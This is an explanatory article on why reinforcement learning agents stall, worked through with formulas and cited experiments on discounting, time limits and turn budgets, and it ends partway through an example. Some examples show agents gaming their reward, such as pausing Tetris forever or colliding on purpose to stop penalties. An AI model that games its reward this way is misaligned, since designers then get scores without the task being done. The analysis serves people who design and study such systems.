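# Stalling in reinforcement learning: when discounting, time limits and turn budgets reward putting off a penalty

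## What stalling is and the terms needed to analyse it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score higher. This training can produce a fault called stalling, in which the software waits, pauses or repeats harmless actions because this scores better than continuing the task, usually because a penalty lies ahead. A stalling learner may be maximising its score very well, so it makes sense to look for the fault in the scoring and timing rules, which the designer chose.

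One of the plainest illustrations of stalling comes from a program that is not a reinforcement learner. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy* (Tom Murphy, 2013) describes software that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. One part reads a short recording of a person playing, picks out bytes of the console's memory that tend to go up, such as those holding the score, the level number or Mario's position, and builds a measure of progress from them. The other part runs the game in an emulator, which can save the game at any moment and return to it, and searches for button presses that raise the measure. It keeps 40 candidate continuations, each up to 800 frames long (about 13 seconds of play), and commits to ten frames at a time.

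The program played Tetris very badly. It stacked the pieces without completing a single line, then paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused. It made better use of pausing in Bubble Bobble. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames, trying candidate continuations until it found a good one, then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters. The program could pause only because Murphy had pressed the pause button in the recordings to get through the menus.

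In the summary of a talk on the work, Murphy describes one program that deduces what winning is and another that searches for ways to win. Neither program trains on rewards or discounts the future, so the Tetris pause is not evidence of how often reinforcement learners stall, though some have stalled in Atari games. The pause does illustrate how a system that picks the highest-scoring option may choose to pause if it can.

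### The vocabulary

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a crate down a steep ramp. The *agent* is the learner that chooses what to do, here the software steering the robot. At each time *step*, the agent chooses one action, such as rolling forward or staying put, and then receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. In this example, the designer sets the reward to +1 for delivering the crate, −1 for dropping it and 0 for everything else. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, such as staying put nine times in ten at the top of the ramp. Training changes the policy.

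Training aims to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, each weighted by the *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action the agent takes now, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 for dropping a crate counts as 1 if the robot drops it now, 0.90 if it does so ten steps later, 0.37 after a hundred steps, and less than 0.01 after five hundred.

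A designer may set γ below 1 without having decided that late accidents matter less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reason for doing so, which is to keep the sum of rewards finite when the interaction may run for ever. γ = 1 works well on a task of fixed length, but they note that practitioners commonly keep it lower anyway to give nearer rewards more priority.

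The *value* of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it under its current policy. If the robot delivers four crates in ten and drops the other six, the top of the ramp has a value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 under a policy of setting off at once, ignoring the few steps the descent takes.

An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting position to a reset. It ends by *termination* when the task itself is over, as when the robot delivers or drops the crate, and by *truncation* when a time limit cuts it off, perhaps after 500 steps with the robot still at the top of the ramp. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, explains in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* that such limits exist partly to stop an agent from wandering in circles for ever or doing nothing. But a limit that ends the episode before the penalty arrives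 can make doing nothing the best policy.

The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats a time limit as termination rather than truncation when the limit is part of the task, like the final whistle in a football match. The agent's observations then need to include the time remaining.

The difference matters because of *bootstrapping*, in which the learner uses its own estimate of future return in place of rewards it has not yet observed. After a termination there is nothing left to estimate, so the last step counts for its reward alone:

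target = r

After a truncation the task could have gone on, so the learner adds its estimate v of the situation where the cut fell:

target = r + γ·v

If the robot runs out of time at the top of the ramp and the estimate there is −0.2, the last step counts as 0 + 0.99 × (−0.2), or about −0.198. If the training code wrongly treats the cut-off as a termination, the same step counts as 0, which leaves out the risk of the descent. But bootstrapping accounts for that risk only when the estimate includes it, and for an agent whose policy is to stay at the top indefinitely, the accurate estimate is zero.

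*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a car race over a set number of laps to show how the choice between termination and truncation affects behaviour. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later, because the episode ends first. If it is a truncation, the agent learns to drive more slowly and safely, as though the race continued.

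The same terms apply to language-model agents. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that operate apps through tool calls. A step is one turn, in which the model issues an action and reads the result. An attempt ends when the model declares the job complete or reaches a limit on turns.

### When delay is the point

Designers sometimes want an agent to put off a penalty. In pole balancing, the textbook example, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it from falling. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page traces the problem to Barto, Sutton and Anderson and offers their reward as an option. With this reward, the agent gets 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step where the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart runs too far from the centre.

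This scheme gives no reward for success. If the fall comes K steps from now, the return is −γ^K, and the only way to improve it is to make K larger. With γ = 0.99, a fall after 50 steps gives −0.61 and a fall after 400 steps gives −0.02, so the agent learns to keep the pole up as long as it can. With γ = 1, every fall gives a return of −1, so an early fall is as good as a late one. The agent can then do better only by lasting until the episode is cut off (at 500 steps in the current version) without falling.

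Waiting can also be an explicit goal. *Let it Cook* (2026) describes agents that learn to commit to doing nothing for long stretches so that they need to observe and decide less often. Task performance comes first, and making fewer decisions only breaks ties. This ordering protects the task as long as the task reward ranks acting above waiting.

On the ramp it doesn't. Setting off now is worth −0.2. Waiting a hundred steps and then setting off is worth −0.2 × 0.37, or about −0.07. Waiting a hundred more is better again, and the comparison comes out the same way at every step, so the robot never leaves the top. The arithmetic is the same as in pole balancing. What has changed is that the designer wanted something on the far side of the risk. (If a dropped crate really is as bad as a delivered one is good, a robot that drops six in ten ought to stay where it is, and the complaint should be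 about its driving.)

If the rest of the episode is worth V, idling for one step first makes the value γV, a change of −(1−γ)V. This change is a loss when V is positive and a gain when V is negative.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of discounting on tasks that give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with partial credit for progress, so there is normally something to gain by finishing. Discounting then acts as what they call a length tax. With γ = 0.95, the trained models' attempts were on average 9% shorter than those of a standard undiscounted method for a model of 4 billion parameters, and 20% shorter for one of 9 billion. Hurrying hurt performance, since going back to γ = 1 raised the share of tasks completed by roughly 3, 10 and 13 percentage points at the three model sizes. The losses from discounting fell mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns. This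 is good evidence that a discount factor changes how long a trained model takes. It does not test the case where V is negative, because failure in these tasks brings no penalty beyond the missing reward.

### Postponing a penalty and escaping it

Waiting can increase an agent's return in two ways, and each needs a different fix. An agent is *postponing* a penalty when it still receives the penalty, but later. It is *escaping* a penalty when it never receives it, either because it waits forever or because the episode ends first.

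Murphy's games include examples of both postponing a loss and avoiding it indefinitely. Murphy remarks that Mario can avoid danger for quite a while by standing at the start of the level until time runs out. But Mario loses a life when time runs out, so standing still only postpones the loss. The paused game of Tetris has no such deadline, so the loss never arrives as long as the game stays paused.

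Last Moment, a toy problem from Pardo and colleagues, isolates escaping. The agent starts in a safe place where it can stay for no reward. It can also jump, once, for a reward of +1, but it then lands in a trap where it receives −1 on every later step. The episode stops after T steps. With T = 10 and no discounting, jumping at once yields 1 − 9 = −8. Staying put for nine steps and jumping on the tenth yields +1, because the episode ends before the agent receives any penalty. An agent that can observe the time step learns to do this, while one that can't does best by never jumping.

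Discounting plays no part in that result. Postponing a penalty raises the return only when γ is below 1, because an undiscounted penalty lowers the return by the same amount whenever it falls. Escaping the penalty raises the return at any γ, so raising γ to 1 removes the incentive to postpone but not the incentive to escape. An agent can escape a penalty only if the cut-off cancels it. In Ma and colleagues' set-up, the environment grades the final state whether the model declares completion or runs out of turns, so the model cannot escape the grade by using up its turns. Animal research has also long distinguished postponement from escape, since a lever press may delay a shock without cancelling it.

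### Behaviour that only looks like stalling

An agent that stands still may be collecting a repeated reward, even if the task has no penalty to avoid. Many simulated-robot tasks pay a small bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen over. Pardo and colleagues saw an agent with γ = 1 that could not observe the time learn to stay actively in place, gathering at least that bonus. If every penalty were removed from the task, an agent that loops for a repeated reward would carry on, while an agent that was stalling to avoid a penalty would no longer have a reason to wait. Gymnasium's pole-balancing task also gives +1 for every step by default, but collecting that reward is the goal of the task.

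Murphy's pauses are hard to classify by this test. The program measured progress by memory bytes that go up, and some of those bytes are frame counters or the position in the background music, which advance however well the game is played. Murphy thinks that paused states in Bubble Bobble probably looked like modest progress for this reason. During development, the habit sometimes grew until every candidate continuation consisted of pressing nothing, and Murphy had to cap the weight of any one move and always keep some random continuations in the pool. So the program may have paused partly to avoid losing and partly because pausing slightly raised its measured progress. In Bubble Bobble, pausing also gave the program time to search, a real benefit that a trained policy without search would not get.

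Slowness can also come from lack of skill. Murphy's first version tried all 256 button combinations at each frame and kept whichever looked best one frame later. Mario twitched in place, because a single frame of input rarely changes anything. In later versions, Mario got stuck on a ledge in the second level and jumped at a wall until time ran out, largely because of a bug in how the program weighted its measures of progress. With the bug fixed, Mario collected the coins on the ledge and jumped back down to continue. In both cases the program was slow because it failed to find moves that would have scored more, not because delay improved its score.

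The distinction between stalling and incompetence is less sharp while a robot is still learning, because the value of acting depends on its skill. A robot that drops nine crates in ten has more to gain from waiting than one that drops two in ten, so incompetence can cause stalling as well as be mistaken for it. A robot that has stopped trying the ramp also gets no practice on it.

Procrastination in the everyday sense is different again. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that some common ways of discounting lead an agent to change its plan as time passes. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) demonstrates an agent that procrastinates under one of them, hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on a reward falls steeply at first and then levels off, for instance as 1/(1+k) for a reward k steps away. Suppose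 a chore gives a reward of −5 when the agent does it and +9 one step later. Doing it now is worth −5 + 9/2 = −0.5, while doing it on the next step is worth −5/2 + 9/3 = +0.5. The agent therefore plans to do the chore on the next step, but when that step comes the calculation is the same and it puts the chore off again.

This cannot happen with an ordinary discount factor. If acting now is worth X, acting one step later is worth γX, which has the same sign. For the robot at the top of the ramp, not going down is the best plan under its return from the first step and remains so for as long as X stays negative, so the robot is not repeatedly failing to carry out a plan to go down later.

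## Calculating whether waiting pays under a discount factor

The robot at the top of the ramp faces a choice that a designer can reduce to one state and two actions. The agent can act, which ends the episode. It then succeeds with probability p and earns a reward R, or fails and receives a penalty P, so the expected value of acting is

X = pR − (1−p)P

The agent can also wait, which incurs the step cost c and leaves it with the same choice at the same odds one step later. In the standard case, R = P = 10 and p = 0.3, so X = 3 − 7 = −4.

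### The threshold

An agent that waits one step and then acts pays c now and receives X a step later, when it counts for γX. Its return is −c + γX. This beats acting at once when −c + γX is greater than X. If X is zero or positive, that cannot happen unless the designer pays the agent to wait. If X is negative, it happens exactly when

c < (1−γ)|X|

An agent that waits for ever pays c at every step, and the discounted sum of those payments gives it a return of W = −c/(1−γ). Setting W greater than X leads to the same inequality. Every wait in between gives the same answer too, because waiting n steps and then acting returns

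γⁿ·X + (1−γⁿ)·W

This is a weighted average of X and W that moves towards W as n grows. If W is better than X, each step of waiting raises the return, so the best policy is never to act. If W is worse, each step lowers the return, so the best policy is to act immediately. This agent never does best by waiting for a while and then acting, whatever the per-step penalty.

In the standard case with γ = 0.99, the threshold is a step cost of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. With a step cost of 0.01, acting at once returns −4, waiting a hundred steps first returns about −2.1, and waiting forever returns −1. With a step cost of 0.05, waiting forever returns −5, so the agent should act at once. At γ = 0.999 the threshold drops to 0.004, so a step cost of 0.01, which was too low to make acting worthwhile at γ = 0.99, is now more than enough.

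The table gives the step cost below which waiting is better than acting, for R = P = 10. When p is 0.5 or higher, X is zero or positive, so waiting has no advantage.

| γ | p = 0.1 (X = −8) | p = 0.3 (X = −4) | p = 0.45 (X = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The threshold works like interest on a debt. Someone who owes 4 and discounts the future by 1% a step gains 0.04 by holding on to the money for one more step. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, reach the same comparison in continuous time, starting from decisions in biology and economics. Their rule is to postpone a loss while it grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. To explain why many people still prefer to get a loss over with, they add a term for dread that builds up during the wait. With a discount rate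 of 5% and dread equal to 2.5% of the loss per unit of time, the total burden falls towards half the original loss as the delay lengthens. With dread at 7.5%, the burden grows with delay, so taking the loss at once is best. In a training set-up, a per-step penalty has the same effect as dread.

The threshold depends on γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that designers often treat γ as a tuning parameter, while economists treat it as a description of a person's preferences. The threshold per second also depends on the length of a step. For a robot that chooses ten actions a second, 0.04 per step is 0.4 per second. If the designer moves to a hundred actions a second and leaves γ at 0.99, the robot gains from waiting whenever the charge is below 4 per second.

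Ma and colleagues prove that the same factor, 1−γ, determines how much an idle turn reduces the return when the remaining rewards are positive. They also measured this effect in real training data, using groups of attempts at the same task in which every attempt succeeded. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average return per turn in 92% to 94% of the groups. Recalculating the same attempts' returns with γ = 1 reduced that share to between 5% and 16%. These figures cannot show whether agents gain from idling before a penalty, because they come only from successful attempts.

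### Setting γ to 1

Without discounting, waiting n steps and then acting returns X − nc, where c is the reward lost per step of waiting. If c is positive, any wait lowers the return. If c is zero, the agent gets −4 whenever it acts, so postponing the penalty gains nothing.

An agent that waits forever at no cost never receives the −4, so its return is 0 and the best policy is still to wait.

Theorists know this difficulty from the stochastic shortest path problem, in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest total expected cost, with no discounting. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) describes zero-cost loops, which an agent may enter and never leave because staying adds nothing to its total cost. Waiting at zero cost is the shortest such loop. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic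 Shortest Path*, use a standard fix, raising every cost below some small positive number ε to ε. Any policy that might never finish then has an infinite expected cost from at least one state, so the best policy is one that finishes. As ε shrinks towards zero, that policy approaches the best of the finishing policies in the original problem.

At γ = 1, any positive step cost eventually makes waiting worse than acting, but a tiny one takes a long time to do so. With c = 0.001, the agent must wait 4,000 steps before the step costs add up to the loss from acting. If the time limit is shorter than that, the agent may still do better by waiting, so the calculation must include the limit too.

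### What a larger penalty does

A designer who sees an agent fail too often may respond by raising the penalty for failure. For an agent that is already waiting, this makes matters worse. Written out in full, the threshold is

(1−γ) × [(1−p)P − pR]

In the standard case, each extra unit of penalty adds 0.007 to the step cost above which the agent will act. Doubling P to 20 makes X = −11 and raises this threshold to 0.11. With P = 100, X is −67 and the threshold is 0.67. A larger penalty also raises the level of skill at which acting becomes worthwhile when there is no step cost. That level is p = P/(R+P), which is one half at P = 10, two thirds at P = 20 and about 91% at P = 100.

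Navigation experiments are consistent with this. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), simulated pedestrians reached their destinations reliably when trained with a collision penalty of around 0.05, and did worse when the penalty was higher or lower. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) describes a task where agents must enter a hallway to reach goals on the far side. If the collision penalty is too large, the agents stay so far from obstacles that they never enter, and if it is too small, they collide on purpose because a collision stops further negative rewards. Neither experiment varied the discount factor or a cost of waiting, so they support the direction of the effect but do not test the formula.

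Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined how heavily published reward functions for self-driving cars penalise crashes. They calculated how likely a safe arrival must be for driving to score as well as staying parked, if the alternative to arriving safely is a crash halfway. In the standard example with free waiting, this probability is the break-even skill P/(R+P). Nine of the reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those scored a certain crash halfway above staying parked. Under all nine, a driver could crash more often per kilometre than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score at least as well as a parked car, based on a rough estimate of how often such teenagers crash.

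These penalties are far too small for a real road, and correcting them makes stalling more likely. If driving should be worthwhile only above a 99% chance of success, then R = 10 requires P = 990. A beginner who succeeds three times in ten then has X = −690, and at γ = 0.99 only a step cost above 6.9 would get it to drive. But that step cost would put a dangerous driver on the road, which the penalty was meant to prevent. Knox and colleagues note that a learner may correctly conclude that it is not yet safe enough to drive and get stuck not moving. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

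A published paper may not give enough detail to check its design for stalling. The calculation requires the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length, and only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely fully described all four.

### Penalties that come anyway

In the standard example, nothing can go wrong while the agent waits. Suppose instead that on every waiting step there is a probability h that the penalty arrives anyway and ends the episode, perhaps because the crate slides off the robot at the top of the ramp. Waiting now beats acting only when

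c < (1−γ)|X| − h(P − γ|X|)

In the standard case at γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.04 − 6.04h. It reaches zero when h is about 0.0066, or about one accident in every 150 waiting steps. Above that rate the agent should act even if waiting has no penalty of its own, since an accident during the wait brings the full penalty of 10, while acting brings a penalty of 4 on average.

The result changes if acting is sure to fail (p = 0). Both choices then lead to the same penalty of 10, and waiting can only delay it. If the accident rate is 0.01 per step, the penalty arrives after 100 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, waiting with no per-step penalty returns about −5, while acting returns −10. At γ = 1 both return −10, so the gain from waiting comes entirely from discounting.

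A penalty can also grow while the agent waits. At γ = 0.99, an agent that loses nothing else by waiting should take the penalty now if the penalty grows by more than about 1% per step. If the penalty always grows more slowly than that, the agent does best to put it off forever, however large it becomes. Tannira and Bettencourt compare this to runaway personal or national debt. If the growth rate starts below the discount rate and later rises above it, the best delay is finite, because the agent gains from waiting only until the two rates are equal.

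The timing of the reward can make delay attractive even on a task worth doing. In the standard example the agent receives R when it acts, so waiting delays both the reward and the penalty. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, simulated students who had to take part in seven hours of research studies during a 16-week semester. When the reward came at the end of the semester, a simulated student with γ = 1 did the work as early as possible, but one with γ = 0.9 per week left it until the end, because putting off the work postponed the effort but not the reward. When the reward came as soon as the student finished the required hours, the delay disappeared even with γ below 1, provided that the effort was proportional to the work. An agent that discounts has the same reason to delay in a training task that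 rewards success only at a fixed final step.

### Waiting that improves the odds

Some waiting is useful. Suppose the robot uses its time at the top to survey the ramp, and each step of surveying raises p by 0.001. After 200 steps with no step penalty, p has reached 0.5 and X has risen from −4 to zero. The robot should keep surveying because X is still growing quickly relative to its size. Under Tannira and Bettencourt's stopping rule, the robot waits while the value of acting grows faster than the discount rate and acts when the two rates are equal. At γ = 0.99, this means about a hundred more steps, until p is close to 0.6. At γ = 0.999, the robot should keep surveying until success is certain, at step 700.

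A higher γ therefore makes waiting more attractive when it is useful and less attractive when it is useless. But an observer may be unable to tell the two apart. For example, if surveying stops helping once p reaches 0.45, X stays at −1, and a robot that can wait without penalty will keep surveying forever.

Information can be worth more than a gradual gain in skill. Suppose three in ten ramps are safe, the other seven are certain to make the robot fail, and the robot can take one step, without penalty, to look at which kind it faces. It can then go down the safe ramps and stay at the top of the others. At γ = 0.99, looking first is worth 0.99 × 0.3 × 10, or 2.97, while going down without looking is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10, or −4.

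Discounting reduces the value of learning what an unknown option pays, as a calculation by Tannira and Bettencourt shows. On each step, an agent can take a safe option with a known payoff or try an unknown one. There is a 30% chance that the unknown option always pays 1 and a 70% chance that it always pays nothing, so one try reveals which. Their formula implies that the agent should try the unknown option unless the safe one pays more than about 0.98 at γ = 0.99, or about 0.46 at γ = 0.5.

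### Plans that hold and plans that slip

An agent with an ordinary discount factor will carry out its plan, whether the plan is to wait forever or to survey for 300 steps and then go. When two future rewards both come one step nearer, the agent divides both their weights by γ, so it still prefers the same one.

Hyperbolic discounting lacks this property. Under the weighting 1/(1+k) that kept the chore from being done, a reward on the next step counts for half as much as a reward now, but a reward 101 steps away counts for 99% as much as one 100 steps away. The agent's preference between two rewards can therefore change as they get closer. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives the example of a choice between $1 on some day and $1.10 the day after. An exponential discounter makes the same choice whenever that day falls, but a hyperbolic one may take the $1 if the day is today and the $1.10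 if it is a year away.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent sticks to its plans in every environment exactly when the weights it applies later are a constant multiple of the weights it gave to the same dates at the start. If the weight depends only on how far away a reward is, only exponential discounting meets this condition. They illustrate the failure with an agent that counts this step and the next equally and ignores everything after that. It can collect a payoff at any time, and the payoff rises the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Because the next payoff is always larger, the agent always plans to collect on the next step and never does. On the same task, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 collects after eight or nine steps.

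The economist George Akerlof told a story of the same kind about a package he kept meaning to post. In the version in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014), sending the package takes a one-off effort, and every day of delay has a small cost. The sender exaggerates any cost that falls today by a factor b. If (b−1) times the effort is more than the daily cost, posting it tomorrow looks better than posting it today, every day until the deadline. With an effort of 10, a daily cost of 1 and b = 1.2, posting today seems to take 2 more effort than it does, so the sender puts it off. Over 30 days this adds 29 in daily costs, and the sender still has to make the effort of 10.

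The condition resembles the threshold for stalling, since both weigh an ongoing loss against a fraction of something unpleasant. But the sender never intended to wait until the deadline, and might do better by foreseeing the delay. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) calls an agent naive if it fails to foresee that its preferences will shift, and sophisticated if it plans around the shift.

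A designer can create slipping plans without a hyperbolic formula by discounting rewards and penalties at different rates. Chebolu and Dayan gave their simulated students a discount factor of 0.9 for rewards and 0.5 for effort. In the first week, the best plan was to start two weeks later. When that week came, the best plan was to wait another two weeks, and so on to the end of the semester. The same can happen in the standard example with p = 0.6, where acting immediately is worth +2 and there is no ordinary reason to wait. With factors of 0.9 for the reward and 0.5 for the penalty, acting three steps from now looks best, at 4.37 − 0.50 = 3.87. Three steps later, waiting another three steps looks best again, so the agent never acts.

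Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, observed an endless delay of this sort in a simulation. Their agent had an exact model of its small environment and planned by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead. At any step it could take a reward of 4, or forgo that reward for six steps in a row to collect 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned a total of 792, while always waiting for the large one earned 33,000.

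The experiments used three kinds of discounting. With exponential discounting, the agent took the small rewards at γ = 0.4 and below and went for the large ones at 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it switched between the two, probably because their values were close and the sampling was imprecise, but a check found that it didn't depart from its plans at any setting. Nor did it do so with power discounting, in which the weight depends on the agent's age and the agent grows more far-sighted over time. With hyperbolic discounting, the agent procrastinated at one of the eleven settings tried. At each of the 200 steps, it planned to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one, but it never set off and earned a total of 792.

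The setting κ = 1.8 is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which gives a reward k steps away the weight 1/(1+κk). Under that formula a larger κ should make the agent more short-sighted, yet Lamont and colleagues report that it became far-sighted above 1.8. The formula also makes the large reward worth about 100 at the moment of choice, compared with about 8 for the small rewards the agent would give up, so the agent should have set off at once. A designer who wants to reproduce the behaviour should recalculate the parameter first. The simulation also included no penalties. It demonstrates procrastination over a large reward, but provides no evidence about how often agents stall to avoid a penalty.

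## Deciding what a time limit tells the learner

In most of the calculations so far, the robot at the top of the ramp could wait indefinitely. In practice, a time limit usually cuts the episode off, and the training code then needs an assumption about the rewards that would have followed. Three assumptions are common, and the same choice arises when a language model has a limit on turns or tokens.

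One option is to treat the cut-off as a true end, worth zero, without letting the agent see how much time is left. If v(s′) is the learner's estimate for the situation s′ it has just reached, the targets are

target = r at any ending, including the time limit

target = r + γ·v(s′) at any other step

A robot at the top of the ramp sees the same thing whether it has 90 steps left or one, so the learner gets two different targets for the same observation. Pardo and colleagues explain that the learner's estimate becomes an inaccurate average of the two.

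The designer can avoid this by adding the number of steps left, m, to what the agent observes. The cut-off still counts as a true end worth zero, but the estimate can now change as the limit approaches:

target = r at any ending, including the time limit

target = r + γ·v(s′, m−1) at any other step

The remaining option is to treat the cut-off as an interruption and bootstrap from the last situation the agent reached:

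target = r at a termination

target = r + γ·v(s′) at any other step, including the time limit

The right choice depends on whether the limit exists outside training. If the limit is real, such as the warehouse closing at step 500, the learner should see the clock. If the designer resets the robot every 500 steps only to vary its practice, the deployed robot will keep working past step 500, so training should bootstrap at the cut-off. Hiding the clock and treating the value after the cut-off as zero suits neither case.

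### How a limit worth zero raises the threshold

In the standard case acting is worth X = −4. Suppose the episode ends after T steps, the cut-off counts as zero and running out of time carries no penalty of its own. A robot that waits throughout then pays the step cost c only T times, for a discounted total of c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ). Stalling beats acting at once when this total is less than |X|, which means

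c < |X|(1−γ)/(1−γᵀ)

Without a time limit, the step cost had to exceed |X|(1−γ), or 0.04 at γ = 0.99, to get the robot moving. A limit of T steps divides this threshold by 1−γᵀ, which always raises it. With T = 100, γᵀ is about 0.37 and the threshold is about 0.063. A step cost of 0.05 was enough without the limit, because waiting forever returned −5. With the limit, waiting returns only −3.17, so the robot does better by staying at the top until the episode ends.

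The same formula holds partway through an episode if T is replaced with the number of steps left. The table gives the step cost below which waiting out the rest of the episode gives the higher return.

| Steps left | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 0.046 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

On the last step, the robot will accept a step cost of up to 4 to avoid an expected loss of 4. A designer should therefore calculate the threshold for the point when the agent usually meets the risk, which may be well into the episode. If the robot spends 80 of its 100 steps driving to the ramp, it has 20 left, and a step cost of 0.1 that would have worked at the start of the episode is less than half the cost needed. The formula also gives the shortest safe limit for a given step cost. At γ = 0.99,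 a step cost of 0.05 works only if the robot has at least 161 steps left when it reaches the ramp.

Raising γ to 1 doesn't help much near the time limit. The threshold becomes |X| divided by the number of steps left. Over the last 20 steps, this is almost the same as the threshold at γ = 0.99, because the robot gains mainly from escaping the penalty and very little from postponing it.

Testing only short waits can mislead a designer about whether stalling pays off. With a limit of 100 steps and a step cost of 0.05, acting at once returns −4. Waiting 10 steps and then acting returns −4.10, waiting 50 steps returns −4.40, and waiting 99 steps and acting on the last one returns −4.63. Each extra step of delay lowers the return, but if the robot waits out the whole episode it gets −3.17, which is better than acting at once. Comparing one step of waiting with none was enough when there was no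 limit, but with a limit the designer also has to check the policy of never acting.

An agent that cannot see the clock may need a still higher step cost. Pardo and colleagues note that if such an agent stays in one place for a whole episode, it experiences the time limit as a 1/T chance of the episode ending at each step. A learner that bootstraps one step at a time therefore estimates the value of waiting as −c/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T)). At T = 100, this is better than −4 for any step cost below about 0.08. But an agent that goes down the ramp immediately never reaches the time limit, so it never experiences an episode ending without the penalty. With a step cost of 0.05, waiting and going down immediately can each be self-sustaining, and the robot may learn either one depending on how it behaved early in training.

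The comparison is simpler when the penalty for doing the task is certain. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) considers simulated pedestrians that lose reward for the energy they use until they reach a goal or run out of time. In its basic model, standing uses 2.23 joules per kilogram each second, and walking at the most efficient speed, about 1.3 metres a second, uses twice that. Without discounting, walking to the goal is therefore worthwhile only if the time limit is more than twice as long as the walk. If the limit is 15 seconds, a pedestrian ten seconds' walk from its goal loses less reward by standing still.

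Even when the time limit is long enough to make walking worthwhile, an untrained pedestrian may still fail to reach the goal. At first it moves at random and rarely arrives, so it uses energy walking and still runs out of time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that it has not learned how to shorten the episode but can easily reduce its effort, so it slows down and eventually stands still.

### What bootstrapping removes and what it leaves

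With bootstrapping, the last waiting step before the cut-off counts the same as any other. If the robot always waits, at a step cost of 0.05, the accurate estimate for the top of the ramp is −5, and the target at the cut-off is −0.05 + 0.99 × (−5) = −5. The robot therefore gains nothing from the limit. The threshold goes back to 0.04 however many steps are left, and acting at −4 is again better than waiting.

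But the threshold is still 0.04, because bootstrapping doesn't change the discounting. With a step cost of 0.01, the estimate for waiting is −1, and the robot stalls with or without a limit. In the pedestrian example, the most efficient policy at a typical γ of around 0.99 can be to stand still, depending on the distance to the goal. Walking uses extra energy immediately, while the energy saved by arriving comes later and is discounted more.

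Setting γ to 1 as well removes the gain from postponing, so any positive step cost lowers the estimate for waiting with each update until the robot acts. If the step cost is zero, the target for waiting equals the current estimate, so a learner whose estimates start at zero keeps waiting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues call γ = 1 the obvious solution to their discounting problem but report that training without discounting is much less stable.

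If the learner has rarely reached the top of the ramp, its value estimate there may be far off, and bootstrapping carries that error into the target. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied positions, because an agent that always starts in the same place may not have time to reach some situations before the cut-off.

### One task, three treatments

Pardo and colleagues compared all three treatments on a small grid with a reward of 50 for reaching a goal in one corner and 20 for reaching a goal in the opposite corner. Each move carries a penalty of 1, staying put carries none, and an episode lasts three steps unless the agent reaches a goal first. The agent starts from a random square, sometimes too far from both goals to reach either in time.

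The agent that could see the clock went for the nearest goal when it had time to reach it and otherwise stalled by staying where it was. This is the best policy if the three-step limit is real, since moving towards an unreachable goal only loses reward. With bootstrapping, the agent always headed for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy if the limit exists only in training.

The agent without either change always headed for the nearest goal, even with no time to get there. In most squares it had one, two or three steps left equally often, so a third of its targets set the next square's value to zero and the rest used its estimated value. Pardo and colleagues' formula gives a square four moves from the 50-point goal a value of about 12, although no agent can reach the goal from there in three steps. Hiding the clock makes this agent move too much but can help keep the robot still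 in the ramp example, so a designer cannot assume it will push behaviour in a particular direction.

A real limit can also make an agent take more risks. In another of their tasks, a car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The car gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

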